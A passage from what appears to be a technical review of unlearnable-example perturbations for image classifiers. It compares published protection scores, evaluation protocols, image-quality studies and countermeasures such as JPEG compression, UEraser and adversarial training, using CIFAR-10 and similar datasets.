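| TAP (targeted) | Features of a chosen wrong class | 100% | 11 hours |
| LSP | Faint blocks based on a list for each class | 100% | 2.5 seconds |
| AR | Values that follow a rule for each class | 39.58% | 4 hours |
| OPS | One pixel with a fixed value for each class | 99.93% | Not measured |

Autoregressive perturbations refute the claim that every effective perturbation is linearly separable. They can still be shortcuts, because a rule about neighbouring pixels predicts the label well even though a linear model can't detect it.

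Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding perturbations from the training set to unrelated clean test images and checking whether the trained model predicted the label that belonged to the perturbation. It did so 99.52% of the time with AR and 88.49% with NTGA, where guessing would give 10%. These models' predictions clearly depended largely on the perturbation rather than the picture. The figure for REM was only 17.97%, although REM perturbations are 100% separable. A model trained on REM images evidently responds differently to the perturbation once it is on a different picture. The shortcut explanation is therefore well supported for several methods, but separability alone doesn't show that a trained model relies on the perturbation by itself.

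### Explanations proposed in 2026

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear shortcuts should hurt linear models most, but don't. Training on EM images reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by about 7 points, from 39.13% to 32.09%, while a ResNet-18 lost 70 points. In the two-feature example, a linear model keeps some weight on the true feature even when it has a perfect shortcut, which suggests one reason for the smaller loss. The objection therefore seems stronger against linear separability as a complete explanation than against shortcuts in general.

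Zhu and colleagues also report that AR perturbations and adversarial perturbations like TAP's have poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. The result for adversarial perturbations conflicts with both earlier tests, possibly because Zhu and colleagues examined whole altered images as well as the perturbations alone.

Their own explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They compare the features a trained network extracts from a clean image with those it extracts from the altered version. If the two sets have little in common, what the network learned from altered images will help little on clean ones. Across ten kinds of perturbation, including random noise, those that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings).

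A correlation like this could be just another way of describing the failure, since a network that relies on perturbations will extract different features when they are missing. Changing the mutual information on purpose gives better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to EM, accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. They also designed a method, MI-UE, which makes the features of all altered images in a class as alike as possible, so that the features contain little information about the original images. MI-UE reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

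Another of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. Adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps altering the images during training to raise the loss, restores most of the accuracy. Mutual information was 0.073 lower with EM images than with clean ones under adversarial training, and 0.072 lower under ordinary training. Yet accuracy fell by half a point under adversarial training and by 70 points under ordinary training, so lower mutual information can't be enough to make a model fail.

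Liu and colleagues propose instead that perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which limits how much it can learn about image content. Their method, PIL, therefore uses a linear classifier as its surrogate. It optimises a perturbation so that the classifier can label the perturbation correctly by itself, but cannot tell the classes apart in the published image, which is the original minus the perturbation. PIL takes 41 seconds to perturb the whole CIFAR-10 set and gives protection comparable to that of much slower methods.

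Liu and colleagues measured linearity by attacking the trained models with a single small step that changes every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. This attack works best on models that are close to linear. They compared models trained on a half-protected dataset with models trained on the clean half alone. With a step of 1/255, the models trained on the half-protected dataset lost 10 to 25 percentage points more accuracy, depending on which of the eight protection methods was used.

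This is indirect evidence, because a model can be vulnerable to small changes for other reasons. TAP, for instance, teaches the model to rely on fragile features and produced the largest extra loss. Linearity also can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier trained on clean images reached 39% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained on EM images reached only 24%, so the ResNet-18 must have learned something misleading as well as something simple.

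## How is protection measured, and what does a score mean?

The 24% that Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured for EM in 2026 is one of several published results for almost the same experiment. Huang and colleagues had measured 19.93% with the same network and CIFAR-10 pictures. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) measured 32.83% in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, and *DiffUE* gives 11.98%. The protocols are much the same, so most of the spread probably comes from training details.

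### The standard protocol

1. Train a network on the unaltered training images and measure its accuracy on the test set. This is the clean baseline.
2. Perturb every training image, within the perturbation budget, and leave the labels alone.
3. Take a new network of the same kind, with fresh random parameters, and train it on the altered images with the same recipe.
4. Measure its accuracy on the unaltered test images.
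5. Compare the result with the clean baseline and with chance level.

The training recipe includes the number of epochs (passes through the training set), the learning rate (the step size α in the update formula) and any random changes to the images during training. The clean baseline helps separate the effect of the perturbations from low accuracy caused by a weak network or a small training set. Random noise is a useful second control. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, random noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.56% to 90.52%, while TAP with the same budget lowered it to 6.25%.

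Most papers use one or more of the same four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from house numbers, at the same size. The fourth is a subset of ImageNet, usually 100 classes of photos at 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers usually test with ResNet-18 and often repeat the test with other networks, such as VGG, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

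The table below gives Huang and colleagues' main results for EM. Each cell lists the clean baseline accuracy, then the accuracy after training on altered images, both in per cent.

| Pictures | Perturbations | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Sample-wise | 95.38 → 35.91 | 96.02 → 8.22 | 95.97 → 7.66 | 96.37 → 10.25 |
| SVHN | Class-wise | 95.29 → 23.44 | 95.98 → 9.05 | 96.25 → 8.94 | 96.36 → 9.10 |
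| CIFAR-10 | Sample-wise | 91.27 → 29.00 | 94.77 → 19.93 | 94.42 → 18.89 | 95.04 → 20.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-wise | 91.57 → 16.93 | 94.95 → 16.42 | 94.37 → 13.45 | 95.12 → 14.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sample-wise | 67.67 → 17.71 | 70.96 → 14.81 | 71.32 → 12.19 | 74.15 → 13.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-wise | 67.89 → 7.13 | 70.50 → 3.95 | 70.48 → 3.80 | 74.51 → 4.75 |
| ImageNet subset | Sample-wise | 48.66 → 11.38 | 60.42 → 12.20 | 61.58 → 11.12 | 63.76 → 15.44 |
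| ImageNet subset | Class-wise | 71.38 → 2.30 | 76.52 → 2.70 | 79.68 → 2.70 | 80.52 → 3.28 |

Take the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the clean model got 9,477 right and the model trained on sample-wise perturbations got 1,993 right. Guessing would get about 1,000. The clean model therefore had an advantage of 8,477 correct answers over guessing, and the perturbations removed 7,484 of them, or 88%. In general,

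share removed = (clean baseline − accuracy after protection) / (clean baseline − chance)

For class-wise perturbations, the share is 92%. The clean baseline in that row is 94.95% rather than 94.77%, presumably because it comes from a separate training run. The 0.18-point gap makes no practical difference.

### Why each score needs its own baseline

On the ImageNet subset, the same ResNet-18 has two clean baselines, 60.42% and 76.52%. The lower one comes from the sample-wise experiment, where Huang and colleagues saved time by training both the clean and the protected model on only 20% of the images. The sample-wise score of 12.20% should therefore be compared with 60.42%. Comparing it with 76.52% would attribute to the perturbations a further 16-point drop that was due to the smaller training set.

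With 100 classes, a score of 12.20% is twelve times chance level, while 19.93% on CIFAR-10 is twice chance level, so the lower score does not necessarily mean better protection. The share removed is 81% in the sample-wise ImageNet experiment and 98% in the class-wise one. Both experiments used a budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 used for the other collections, so they are weak evidence of how well EM would protect large photos at 8/255.

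Other papers use different ImageNet subsets. Qin and colleagues use 20,000 training photos and report a clean baseline of 72.44%, and *DiffUE* reports 82.54%.

The accuracy a model can reach without looking at the pictures also depends on how common each class is in the test set. About a fifth of SVHN's test pictures show the digit 1, so a model that always answers "1" scores nearly 20%, almost twice the 10% expected from random guessing. In Qin and colleagues' tests, AR reduced accuracy on SVHN to 19.23%, which a model could reach by always answering "1".

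### Choices that move a score

In separate tests in 2023, Qin and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures protected by the same seven methods. Their clean baselines were almost identical, but several of their other results differed widely.

| Training images | Accuracy in Qin and colleagues (%) | Accuracy in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 (%) |
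|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.32 | 94.37 |
| TAP | 6.27 | 7.96 |
| AR | 11.74 | 13.77 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 25.75 |
| OPS | 14.69 | 15.35 |
| REM | 17.47 | 26.86 |
| EM (sample-wise) | 20.78 | 24.56 |
| NTGA | 22.76 | 40.78 |

LSP and REM protect better than EM in the first column but slightly worse in the second. A new method's five-point lead over an old one may therefore come from the training recipe, unless the same researchers tested both methods in the same way.

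The learning rate is one likely cause. Both groups started at 0.1, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues lowered it smoothly over 60 epochs, while Qin and colleagues halved it every 100 epochs. Qin and colleagues report training for 200 epochs in their main text but 50 in their list of settings. If 50 is right, their learning rate never fell. Huang and colleagues started at 0.025. The perturbations may have differed too, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used datasets published by each method's developers, while Qin and colleagues made many of theirs from code. Because several things changed at once, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

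#### Final or best epoch

A network's accuracy on clean pictures can rise in the first few epochs and then collapse. In their 2022 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 sets of perturbations and recorded the final accuracy and the highest accuracy reached during training.

| Perturbations on CIFAR-10 | Highest accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
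| EM, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| EM, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| TAP, 100 optimisation steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| TAP, 250 optimisation steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Four coloured squares, class-wise | 24.51 | 11.45 |

Class-wise random noise gives excellent protection as measured by final accuracy, far better than sample-wise EM, but a trainer who stops when accuracy peaks gets a model that classifies about two-thirds of images correctly. The ranking of the two versions of TAP also depends on the measure, because 250 steps give the lower final accuracy and 100 steps give the lower peak. With 250 steps, accuracy peaked at epoch 8.

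Peaks were lower for perturbations that the network learned quickly. This fits the idea of a shortcut, because a network that finds the added pattern early has had less time to learn from the picture itself.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue for reporting peak accuracy because trainers routinely keep whichever version of a model did best on held-out pictures, and so could escape the perturbations without knowing about them. This is a good argument if the held-out pictures are clean. Accuracy on protected pictures stays high, as *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* points out, so a trainer who has only those would have no reason to stop at epoch 8. But a trainer with even a hundred clean labelled photos could easily tell a 57% model from an 8% one. The relevant number is therefore peak accuracy if the trainer has some clean photos, and final accuracy otherwise.

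#### Augmentation, architecture and seed

Training usually includes augmentation, or random changes to the pictures such as crops and flips. Some common kinds weaken protection even when the trainer doesn't suspect that the pictures are protected. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, raised accuracy on sample-wise EM from 19.93% to 58.51% in Huang and colleagues' tests, though only to 31.14% in Qin and colleagues'. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, made no real difference to accuracy on EM but raised it on OPS from 14.69% to 52.98%, probably because the square sometimes covers the one altered pixel. Methods designed to remove perturbations often recover much more accuracy.

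The choice of network matters most where protection is incomplete. With TAP at 8/255, Fowl and colleagues measured accuracies between 6.11% and 10.98% on five architectures. At 4/255, accuracies ranged from 33.99% to 52.97%. A VGG network had the highest accuracy both times. In Huang and colleagues' table, VGG-11 also had the highest accuracy on SVHN, at 35.91%, while the other three networks were near 10% or below.

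Such gaps also appear with LSP, which has no surrogate, so a poor match between the surrogate and the trainer's network cannot be their only cause. In Qin and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 reached 13.06% accuracy when trained on LSP-protected images, while four other networks reached between 16.82% and 19.23%. Some architectures evidently rely on a given pattern less than others.

The random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the images, seems to matter less. Fowl and colleagues report a TAP result of 6.25 ± 0.17% for ResNet-18, and the largest spread in the same experiments is 1.23 points. A test set of 10,000 images also adds a standard error of about 0.4 points when accuracy is near 20%, so a half-point lead over a rival method means very little.

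### Scores below chance

TAP's 6.27% accuracy in Qin and colleagues' tests is below chance. Random guessing would get about 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures right, and rarely more than 60 above or below that, but the TAP model got 627 right. A model must have learned something about the classes to avoid the correct answer this consistently.

A two-class classifier that is right 10% of the time becomes 90% accurate if you swap its answers. With ten classes, a trainer can undo the errors only if they follow a pattern. They do with TAP, because the trained model confuses pairs of classes that the protector chose. A trainer with some clean labelled pictures could find out which class each answer usually corresponds to and relabel it. How much accuracy this would recover depends on how regular the errors are, which you can't tell from a single score.

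A model that has learned nothing about the classes scores at chance level, here 10%. A score well below that, such as 6.27%, is evidence that the model has learned something about the classes but attached it to the wrong names. As delivered, a 6% model and a 10% model are equally useless to the trainer's customers, so there is no good reason to rank methods by the lowest accuracy, which treats the difference as an improvement in protection. A score of exactly 10% also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing.

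### Do the images stay usable?

Protection has to lower accuracy and still leave a picture that its owner is willing to post. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change separately, up or down, by about 3% of the brightness range. In a patch of plain sky where every pixel has the value 200, one pixel can drop to 192 while its neighbour rises to 208. A pattern of these 16-level differences is much easier to see on sky than on grass or hair. *DiffUE* deliberately uses pictures with light backgrounds to show the flaws in earlier methods.

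#### Budgets in different units

EM limits the change to each pixel value, LSP and AR limit the overall size of the change, and OPS limits the number of altered pixels. These limits cannot be fairly converted into one another. For example, turning a single pixel from black to white leaves a white dot and gives an overall size of √3, or 1.73. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives almost the same overall size, but it adds a faint texture over the whole picture.

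On a CIFAR-10 picture, LSP's limit of 1.30 allows an average change of about 6 brightness levels per value, and AR's limit of 1.00 allows about 4.6 (both are root-mean-square averages). On a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, 1.30 allows an average of less than one level per value, because the change is spread over more pixels. Papers don't always test a method at the same limit. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) tests LSP at 1.0, so its LSP results are not directly comparable with those at 1.30.

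Newer methods may work with smaller perturbations. In 2021, halving TAP's perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 weakened its protection, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.25% to 40.14%. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports accuracy of 11.3% on SVHN and 1.6% on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 2/255. It also shows that its larger perturbations visibly degrade the images.

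#### Asking people

Many papers assume without testing that perturbations of 8/255 are invisible. Huang and colleagues relied on earlier adversarial research for this, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 paper cites Huang and colleagues as having established it. Fowl and colleagues call 4/255, half the usual budget, "almost imperceptible", which does not support the claim that 8/255 is invisible.

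Studies with human viewers are rarer, and most tested perturbations made for other purposes. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals with altered copies and rated the difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2) or annoying (3). The average stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255. Many people could still have noticed the change when the average was below 2, which weakens the case for treating 8/255 as imperceptible.

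*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a study in which 330 people saw bird photos one at a time and were asked whether each was altered. They recognised more than 80% of the altered photos at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes.

The result was milder for faces in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), where volunteers tried to pick the altered photo from a pair. At 4/255 they did no better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. They chose wrongly 39.2% of the time at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255.

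Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants beforehand what the noise looked like, so someone scrolling through a social network would notice less than they did. But the photo's owner knows it has changed and has to decide whether to post it.

*DiffUE* comes closest to testing that decision. Its developers recruited 26 photographers, 13 digital artists and 17 social media creators, and included some of the participants' own portraits. At a budget of 4/255, the participants accepted 56.5% of EM images and 19.2% of REM images as usable, compared with 98.5% of unaltered ones. *DiffUE*'s own images, which alter features such as lighting and tone, also reached 98.5%. The participants saw the clean version alongside the others, and the developers of a competing method ran the study, both of which may have affected the exact percentages. Still, EM and REM had the same budget but very different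 acceptance rates, which suggests that the budget is a poor measure of how visible the changes are.

#### Image-quality scores

Some papers use formulas in place of viewers. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average size of the change:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r)

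Here r is the root-mean-square change in brightness levels, and a higher PSNR means a closer copy. If no value changes by more than 8 levels, r can't exceed 8 and PSNR can't fall below 30.07.

This gives a quick check on published scores, and *DiffUE*'s comparison fails it. It lists a PSNR of 29.09 for EM and 23.30 for REM on ImageNet pictures with a stated budget of 8/255. REM's score corresponds to an average change of about 17 levels, more than twice the permitted maximum. Resizing or a different PSNR calculation might explain the discrepancy, but as they stand, the scores can't come from pictures that stayed within the budget. *DiffUE*'s own pictures have a PSNR of 32.93, which means an average change of nearly 6 levels, although the paper equates its setting with a maximum of 4. These discrepancies also raise doubt about whether the pictures in the user study kept to their stated limit.

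Even when calculated correctly, PSNR doesn't depend on where the image was changed. The same amount of noise gives the same value on a cheek as in a hedge, so PSNR can't replace asking people who might post the picture whether they find the change acceptable.

### What a complete report should contain

A report of a protection score needs enough detail for a reader to repeat the experiment and see what the score leaves out. Huang and colleagues give most of this detail, but not all of it, for their best-known result, 19.93%. A full report also includes results under countermeasures.

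| What to report | The sample-wise EM result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Pictures, and how many were altered | All 50,000 training pictures |
| Budget, with its unit | 8/255 for each pixel value |
| Surrogate and trainer's network | ResNet-18 for both |
| Training recipe | 60 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.025 and falls smoothly; random shifts, crops, flips and rotations |
| Clean baseline and chance level | 94.77% and 10% |
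| Final accuracy | 19.93% |
| Highest accuracy during training | A learning curve, but no figure in the main table |
| Accuracy with other networks | 18.89% to 29.00% |
| Spread over repeated runs | Not in the main table |
| Which classes the model confuses | Shown only for experiments that protected some of the classes |
| Whether people accept the pictures | Assumed from earlier research |

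## Does protection survive a trainer who tries to remove it?

The 19.93% in Huang and colleagues' best-known experiment is the accuracy of a passive trainer, who runs an ordinary training program on the altered images. A trainer who suspects protection can compress the pictures first, train in a different way, or try several approaches and keep the best model. What matters to the protector is the highest accuracy that any of these approaches reaches:

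worst case = max over g in G of A(g)

Here G is the set of training procedures that researchers have tried, and A(g) is the clean test accuracy of the model that procedure g produces. G includes ordinary training, so the worst case can't be lower than the usual score. Adding a countermeasure to G can't lower the worst case either. A high worst case therefore shows that protection has failed, but a low one may only mean that nobody has tried the right countermeasure yet.

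A trainer without clean labelled images can't easily tell which countermeasure worked best. This matters less if one countermeasure works against nearly every kind of perturbation, because the trainer can then use it without comparing it to others.

### How a trainer can remove perturbations

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) sorts countermeasures into those that process the images before training, those that change the training itself, and those that clean the images with a generative model. Unless another source is named, the accuracies below come from Qin and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, APBench, and are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which reaches 94.32% when trained on unprotected images.

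#### Augmentation and compression

Common augmentations do little to remove protection. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix (which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels) left accuracy at 43% or lower for seven of the nine protection methods in the benchmark. The exceptions were OPS, where CutMix reached 64.72%, and HYPO, which barely protected the images to begin with. The benchmark's low scores for Gaussian blur don't show that blurring fails, because its blur hardly changes the pictures. The standard deviation is 0.1 pixels, which gives a neighbouring pixel about e⁻⁵⁰ of the centre pixel's weight.

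Converting the pictures to greyscale raised accuracy on EM from 20.78% to 92.03%, so EM's perturbations evidently depend on colour. Greyscale barely helped against TAP (11.01%) and OPS (19.88%). JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked more consistently. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, low enough to damage a picture visibly, it gave accuracies between 68.72% and 85.44% for all nine methods.

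#### Projecting out linear patterns

Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes use of the fact that many perturbations are linearly separable. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the protected images. Its weights for each class form a direction in the space of pixel values, and the trainer removes from every image whatever lies along those directions:

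x_clean = x − Σ (x · q_i) q_i

The q_i are the classifier's directions, made orthogonal and scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-feature example, the maximum-margin classifier puts all its weight on the added feature, so projection removes that feature and leaves the true one, which predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. The method should help much less against AR, because a linear model can't find most of AR's patterns.

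#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the trainer's ordinary objective with

min over θ of E_train[ max over η of L(f(x′ + η; θ), y) ], where ‖η‖ ≤ ρ

Here x′ is a protected image, η is the trainer's change to it, and ρ is the trainer's radius, which limits η just as the budget limits the protector's perturbation. A model can't rely on a faint pattern that the trainer keeps disrupting.

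Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, varied the radius. TAP stopped protecting the images at the smallest value they tried, 1/255, where accuracy rose from 22.51% to 92.16%. This fits the earlier finding that TAP relies on real but fragile features. EM still worked at 1/255, where accuracy was 22.08%, but accuracy rose to 71.43% at 2/255 and 88.62% at 4/255. Training on clean images at 4/255 gave 89.51%, so EM lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point at that radius.

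Adversarial training fails against OPS, reaching only 14.95% accuracy in the benchmark. This is probably because the trainer can change each pixel by at most 8/255, while OPS can change its single pixel by any amount.

#### Loss-maximising augmentation

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, replaced the small perturbation η with much larger but natural-looking changes. Their method, UEraser, makes five randomly altered versions of each picture, computes the loss on each, and trains only on the version with the highest loss. The alterations include changing brightness and contrast unevenly and swapping the colour channels. The protective perturbation is designed to lower the loss, so the version with the highest loss is probably one whose alterations badly damaged the perturbation. In the benchmark, a variant of UEraser that does this throughout training reached at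 least 77.99% accuracy against all nine protection methods, and more than 90% against five. A trainer could therefore use it without knowing which method was applied to the pictures.

A variant called UEraser-Lite needs less computation because it makes one altered version of each picture instead of comparing several. It reached between 84.92% and 92.08% accuracy on the five protection methods in the UEraser paper. This suggests that augmentation can work, and that earlier augmentations failed because they were too mild or the wrong kind.

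#### Cleaning with a generative model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. AVATAR, a countermeasure by Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, adds noise to a protected picture to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. It works best against AR (88.60%) and TAP (87.75%), and worst against OPS (66.16%). The trainer needs a diffusion model that already handles similar pictures, which may be harder to find for medical scans than for everyday photos.

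#### Changing what the network learns first

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, looked for the part of the network most responsible for the collapse in clean test accuracy after the first few epochs. They transplanted parts of a network trained on clean pictures into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of the new network on protected pictures. Transplanting the early layers gave higher test accuracy than transplanting the late ones.

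Their countermeasure therefore slows learning in the early layers first. It monitors how tightly the network's internal responses cluster by class, since unusually tight clusters suggest that the network is learning the perturbation. When the clustering passes a threshold, the countermeasure restores a saved copy of the model and lowers the learning rates.

This weakens the argument that a trainer without clean pictures has no reason to stop early, because the warning sign comes from the protected pictures themselves. Someone still has to choose a sensible threshold.

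Self-supervised learning also changes what the network learns first, because its first stage uses no labels. A common version, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered copies of the same picture. The trainer then fits a simple linear classifier to those outputs. A pattern that the alterations destroy doesn't help in the first stage, even if it predicts the label perfectly. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a 2024 conference) reports 88.45% on EM and 87.79% on OPS with this method. The linear classifier still needs labelled pictures, and the result might be worse if the only ones available carry perturbations.

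A trainer can also start from a pretrained model, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines this weakness in the protection. A trainer with access to the protection tool can also learn to reverse the perturbations.

### The ranking under the worst countermeasure

APBench tested nine protection methods against eight countermeasures and four common kinds of augmentation. The table below lists the methods from lowest to highest accuracy under ordinary training. HYPO (hypocritical perturbations) lowers the loss as EM does, but uses a surrogate that has already finished training. The last column gives the highest accuracy reported for each method in one of three other papers. The figures for TAP and NTGA come from Fang and colleagues; those for LSP and OPS come from Huang, Styborski and colleagues; and the rest come from Qin and colleagues' UEraser paper.

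| Method | Ordinary training (%) | Highest in APBench (%) | Highest in the other papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 6.27 | 87.75 (AVATAR) | 92.16 (adversarial training) |
| AR | 11.74 | 90.12 (UEraser) | 93.16 (UEraser) |
| LSP | 13.06 | 92.83 (UEraser) | 88.87 (self-supervised) |
| OPS | 14.69 | 78.48 (JPEG) | 87.79 (self-supervised) |
| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | 92.17 (UEraser) | Not tested |
| REM | 17.47 | 92.43 (UEraser) | 91.02 (UEraser) |
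| EM | 20.78 | 93.61 (UEraser) | 95.24 (UEraser) |
| NTGA | 22.76 | 86.78 (UEraser) | 89.41 (adversarial training) |
| HYPO | 70.38 | 88.44 (UEraser) | 88.90 (adversarial training) |

A method's score under ordinary training is a poor guide to how well it protects against a trainer who tries to remove the protection. Under ordinary training, TAP ranks first by a wide margin and NTGA ranks second to last. In the benchmark's worst case, OPS ranks first at 78.48%, NTGA second and TAP third. LSP drops from third to eighth. HYPO, which gives almost no protection under ordinary training, comes fourth, ahead of AR, LSP and REM.

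The worst-case ranking isn't much of a guide either, because worst-case scores span only 15 percentage points, compared with 64 for ordinary scores. Even with OPS, which ranks first, the trainer's model can still classify nearly four in five images correctly.

These figures date from August 2023. The benchmark's 2024 journal version covers the same number of methods and countermeasures and also concludes that existing methods are inadequate for protecting privacy. Other researchers found a higher worst case for OPS, 87.79% instead of 78.48%. If you take the higher figure in each row, all nine methods lie between 87.79% and 95.24%, and OPS loses most of its lead over the others.

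Combining results from different papers requires some caution. Protection was already somewhat weaker under ordinary training for the OPS images in the self-supervised test, where accuracy was 27.24%, and for the TAP images in Fang and colleagues' test, where it was 22.51%. But this can hardly explain a rise to around 90%. The 95.24% for EM is slightly above that paper's clean baseline of 94.78%, probably because strong augmentation also improves a model trained on clean images.

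#### Stronger perturbations and larger pictures

Protectors could respond by raising the perturbation budget. Qin and colleagues doubled it to 16/255 for EM and REM and tested four countermeasures. The highest accuracy with any of them fell from 93.61% to 88.09% for EM and from 92.43% to 83.65% for REM. The added protection is small given how much more easily people notice the perturbations.

The photos people post are much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, but it is unclear whether their size makes protection harder to remove. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, training on a 100-class ImageNet subset gave 72.44% accuracy with clean photos. With protected photos, they recovered accuracy to only 44.07% for EM and 42.14% for REM, though to 63.28% for LSP. That training set had only 200 photos per class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues trained on a full set of REM photos from 100 classes, combined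 greyscale with JPEG, and reached 67.52%. The same processing gave 71.58% on clean photos, so REM lowered accuracy by only about four points. The benchmark's lower figures may therefore be due more to the small training set or the recipe than to the size of the photos.

OPS does particularly badly on large photos. Huang, Styborski and colleagues altered five pixels instead of one, and a model with ordinary training still reached 51.00% accuracy. They attribute this to random crops, which are standard when training on photos of this size. Zhang and colleagues also found that cropping weakens OPS at high resolution.

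### REM and the argument about what makes it work

REM was the protectors' answer to adversarial training. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, start from an explanation of why EM fails. EM makes the loss on each image very low, but the trainer's perturbation η pushes it up again, and the network then has a reason to learn from the picture. REM therefore looks for a perturbation that keeps the loss low even after the trainer has done its worst:

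min over θ of E_train[ min over δ_x of ( max over η of L(f(x + δ_x + η; θ), y) ) ]

The protector's δ_x stays within the budget ε, and the trainer's η stays within a radius ρ that the protector has to guess. If ρ is at least as large as ε, the trainer can choose η = −δ_x, which cancels the perturbation and restores the original picture. The highest loss over η is then at least as high as the loss on the original, whatever δ_x the protector chooses. Fu and colleagues therefore need ρ to be smaller than ε, and the usual choice is ρ = 4/255 with ε = 8/255.

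The first version of the method failed under ordinary random crops and flips. The revised method averages the loss over many random transformations of each picture while computing the perturbation. This protects against the transformations included in that average, but a trainer can use others.

#### Changing the trainer's settings

In Fang and colleagues' tests with a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-18 trained on images protected by REM reached 48.16% accuracy, compared with 88.62% for EM. REM gave much better protection, but 48% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

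REM's protection also depends heavily on the trainer's network. A VGG-16 reached 65.23%, and a DenseNet-121 reached 82.38%, less than a point below the 83.27% it reached on clean pictures with the same training. In APBench, which used a radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 77.46%. REM was designed to withstand adversarial training, but a trainer can defeat it more simply by skipping adversarial training and converting the pictures to greyscale, which gives 92.27%.

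#### Is REM really EM?

Fang and colleagues argue that REM is fundamentally the same method as EM. In their reading, REM's formula changes which images the perturbation is for, but the surrogate still trains much as it does in EM and so never becomes robust. In a test reported in their supplementary material, perturbations made according to this reading allowed 88.70% accuracy under adversarial training, almost exactly EM's 88.62%. Perturbations from the code that Fu and colleagues released allowed only 48.16%. The difference comes from an extra step in the code, which perturbs the images again before updating the surrogate, so that the surrogate also undergoes adversarial training.

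The experiment is useful, but the claim that the paper and the code disagree seems too strong, because the step-by-step algorithm in Fu and colleagues' paper includes the same extra step. The version Fang and colleagues tested is better described as REM with an essential part removed. Their result shows that REM's resistance comes from a robust surrogate, but not that REM as people use it is the same as EM.

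Their own method builds on this. It computes each perturbation against an adversarially trained surrogate, without the inner search for η, and adds a penalty that pushes the surrogate towards giving every class equal probability on clean images. Under adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy fell to 23.12% for a ResNet-18 and 18.67% for a wide ResNet, but a DenseNet-121 still reached 72.42%. Using a DenseNet-121 as the surrogate lowered that to 58.66% but raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 58.77%. The main experiments cover only ordinary and adversarial training, so given what greyscale does to REM, 23.12% can't be taken as this method's worst case.

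*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, from November 2025, reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on the original pictures, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. This implies a baseline of 96%, well above what adversarial training achieves even on clean pictures in Fang and colleagues' tests. Part of the drop therefore comes from adversarial training itself, not the perturbations. A ten-class model with 74.5% accuracy might also be good enough for some customers.

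### Filters in place of added noise

Most of the methods so far add small amounts to some pixel values. Qin and colleagues suggested in 2023 trying changes to image content instead, which might be harder to undo. Several methods do this, including *DiffUE*, which changes lighting and tone.

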